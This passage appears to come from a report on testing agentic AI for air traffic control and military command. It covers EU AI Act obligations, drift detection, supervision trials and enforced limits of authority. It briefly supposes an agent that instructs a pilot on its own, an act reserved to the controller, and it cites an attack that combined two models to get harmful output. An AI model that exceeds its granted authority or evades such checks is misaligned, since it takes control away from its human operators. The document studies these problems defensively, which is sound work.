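This gap may explain why some aviation papers claim that EU law bars language models from safety-critical systems, although the AI Act contains no such ban. The Act's list of prohibited practices covers uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and doesn't single out language models. An AI system that serves as a safety component can be high-risk, but high-risk systems are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. According to one of the Act's recitals, general-purpose AI systems may be high-risk themselves or form part of high-risk systems.

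In practice, a supplier wanting to put a language model in a control tower would still struggle to get approval, because it would have no agreed way to show compliance. EASA can remove that obstacle by writing guidance, without the legislation that lifting a ban would require.

Under the Act, someone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also become its provider and take on the provider's duties. An employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants is one example. This at least gives testers a specific use to test and makes somebody responsible for the result.

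### Which testing assumptions agents weaken

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, using tools such as databases and messaging. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support claims about agents. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

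| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines tools in sequences that nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools is fixed | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small difference at one step affects all later steps |
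| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | What it remembers alters its behaviour, with no new version |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text written during the task |
| An operator can supervise the system | It acts faster and less predictably than she can follow |

The retesting rules are harder to apply to the fifth row. An agent in the tower might remember that controllers have often rejected its proposals in fog, and start to propose longer gaps between aircraft. Its version number hasn't changed, so a rule that depends on declared updates won't trigger a test. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically replaying a sample of live inputs through it. If its outputs differ more and more from those of the agent in service,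 that agent has drifted from the approved version. Testers first have to measure how much two runs of the same frozen copy differ, or they may mistake ordinary variation for drift.

For the seventh row, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests. Together they produced harmful output 43% of the time. The experiment shows that testing each model's safety separately can miss failures of the combined system, but because the attack was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary combinations fail.

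The evidence for the full list is less direct, because Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods without testing any agents. They conclude that broad claims about a whole agentic system lack support, but that narrower claims are still possible if the methods mature. For example, a supplier might be able to show that an agent is reliable at proposing landing orders for one runway, within a measured range of variation from run to run.

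They list supervisability as the eighth assumption but don't assess how to restore it, for two reasons. It depends on the operator and the system together, and testing it requires experiments with people, which were outside their review. Also, judging whether an operator relies on an agent to the right degree requires a stable measure of how well the agent performs.

That second reason is only partly convincing. Testers need the agent's error rate to predict how many errors will reach the runway, but without it they can still plant unacceptable actions and count how many the operator stops. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that leaving this work for later also has a drawback. Until criteria for supervision exist, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, with no evidence that she can control the agent.

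### Three tiers of team evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues propose evaluating AI with people at the center, and they divide the work into three tiers to manage the cost. The cheapest tier tests the AI alone, to screen for basic capability. The second uses simulated users, for quick changes to how the AI works with people. The third uses real participants, for systems close to deployment or for setting a baseline in a new field.

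They also suggest different measures for different kinds of teamwork. If the AI recommends and a person decides, testers should measure how well the person judges when to override it. If the AI decides and a person supervises, they should measure how many errors the person detects and how long the person can stay attentive. The tower assistant needs both sets of measures because it recommends an order that takes effect unless the controller objects.

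The tiers include experiments on supervision, which helps with the problem Richard and colleagues leave open. But Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about developing new models, where most versions never reach users. When a system is already in service, every update is close to deployment, so their rule would either require real participants each time or let the supplier decide when an update matters.

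A compatibility threshold could determine which updates need a new trial with controllers. Suppose the tower's supplier releases an update every month and tests each one on recorded traffic. It runs a trial with controllers only if the new version makes errors in more than 1% of the cases the old one got right, or performs clearly worse in any listed condition. The update in the example would require a trial because it introduced errors in 2.6% of those cases. The airport could also hold a trial once a year, regardless of updates, to catch changes in controllers' habits.

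Simulated controllers can't replace these trials, because their behaviour comes from records of people who were using the old version.

### Limits of authority

A system's knowledge limits concern whether its answer is likely to be right. An agent also needs *limits of authority*, which set out what it may do even when it is right. An agent in the tower might correctly calculate that holding one flight for ten minutes would clear a queue, then instruct the pilot to wait, which only the controller may do. A confidence threshold wouldn't stop the agent, because its confidence would be high and justified.

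In a military example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force is committed. A conventional test plan could put both proposals in the same class, "reassign a unit", and test only one. The agent can do whatever its tools allow, whether or not a commander intended it to. Somebody therefore has to write down which reassignments it may make alone, which need approval and which it may never make.

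Software can enforce some of these limits by checking each action before the agent carries it out. "Never send an instruction to a pilot" is easy to check, while "avoid disrupting traffic" is too vague. Another approach is to require that the agent obey a rule with at least a stated probability. This can sound safer than it is. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and has a 99.9% chance of complying each time, the chance that it gets through an eight-hour shift without a violation is

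0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ = 20%,

assuming that the actions are independent. For serious actions, removing the tool or blocking the action is better than relying on the agent to comply.

Requiring a controller's approval limits an agent less if she has to give it too often. If the agent needed permission for all 200 actions, she would get a request every 18 seconds. If only one action in 20 needed it, she would get one every six minutes and could look at each properly. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, so they want to record which recommendations operators reject and why. Testers could also insert requests that exceed the agent's authority. If controllers approve 18 out of 20 of these requests, the airport should block those actions in software.
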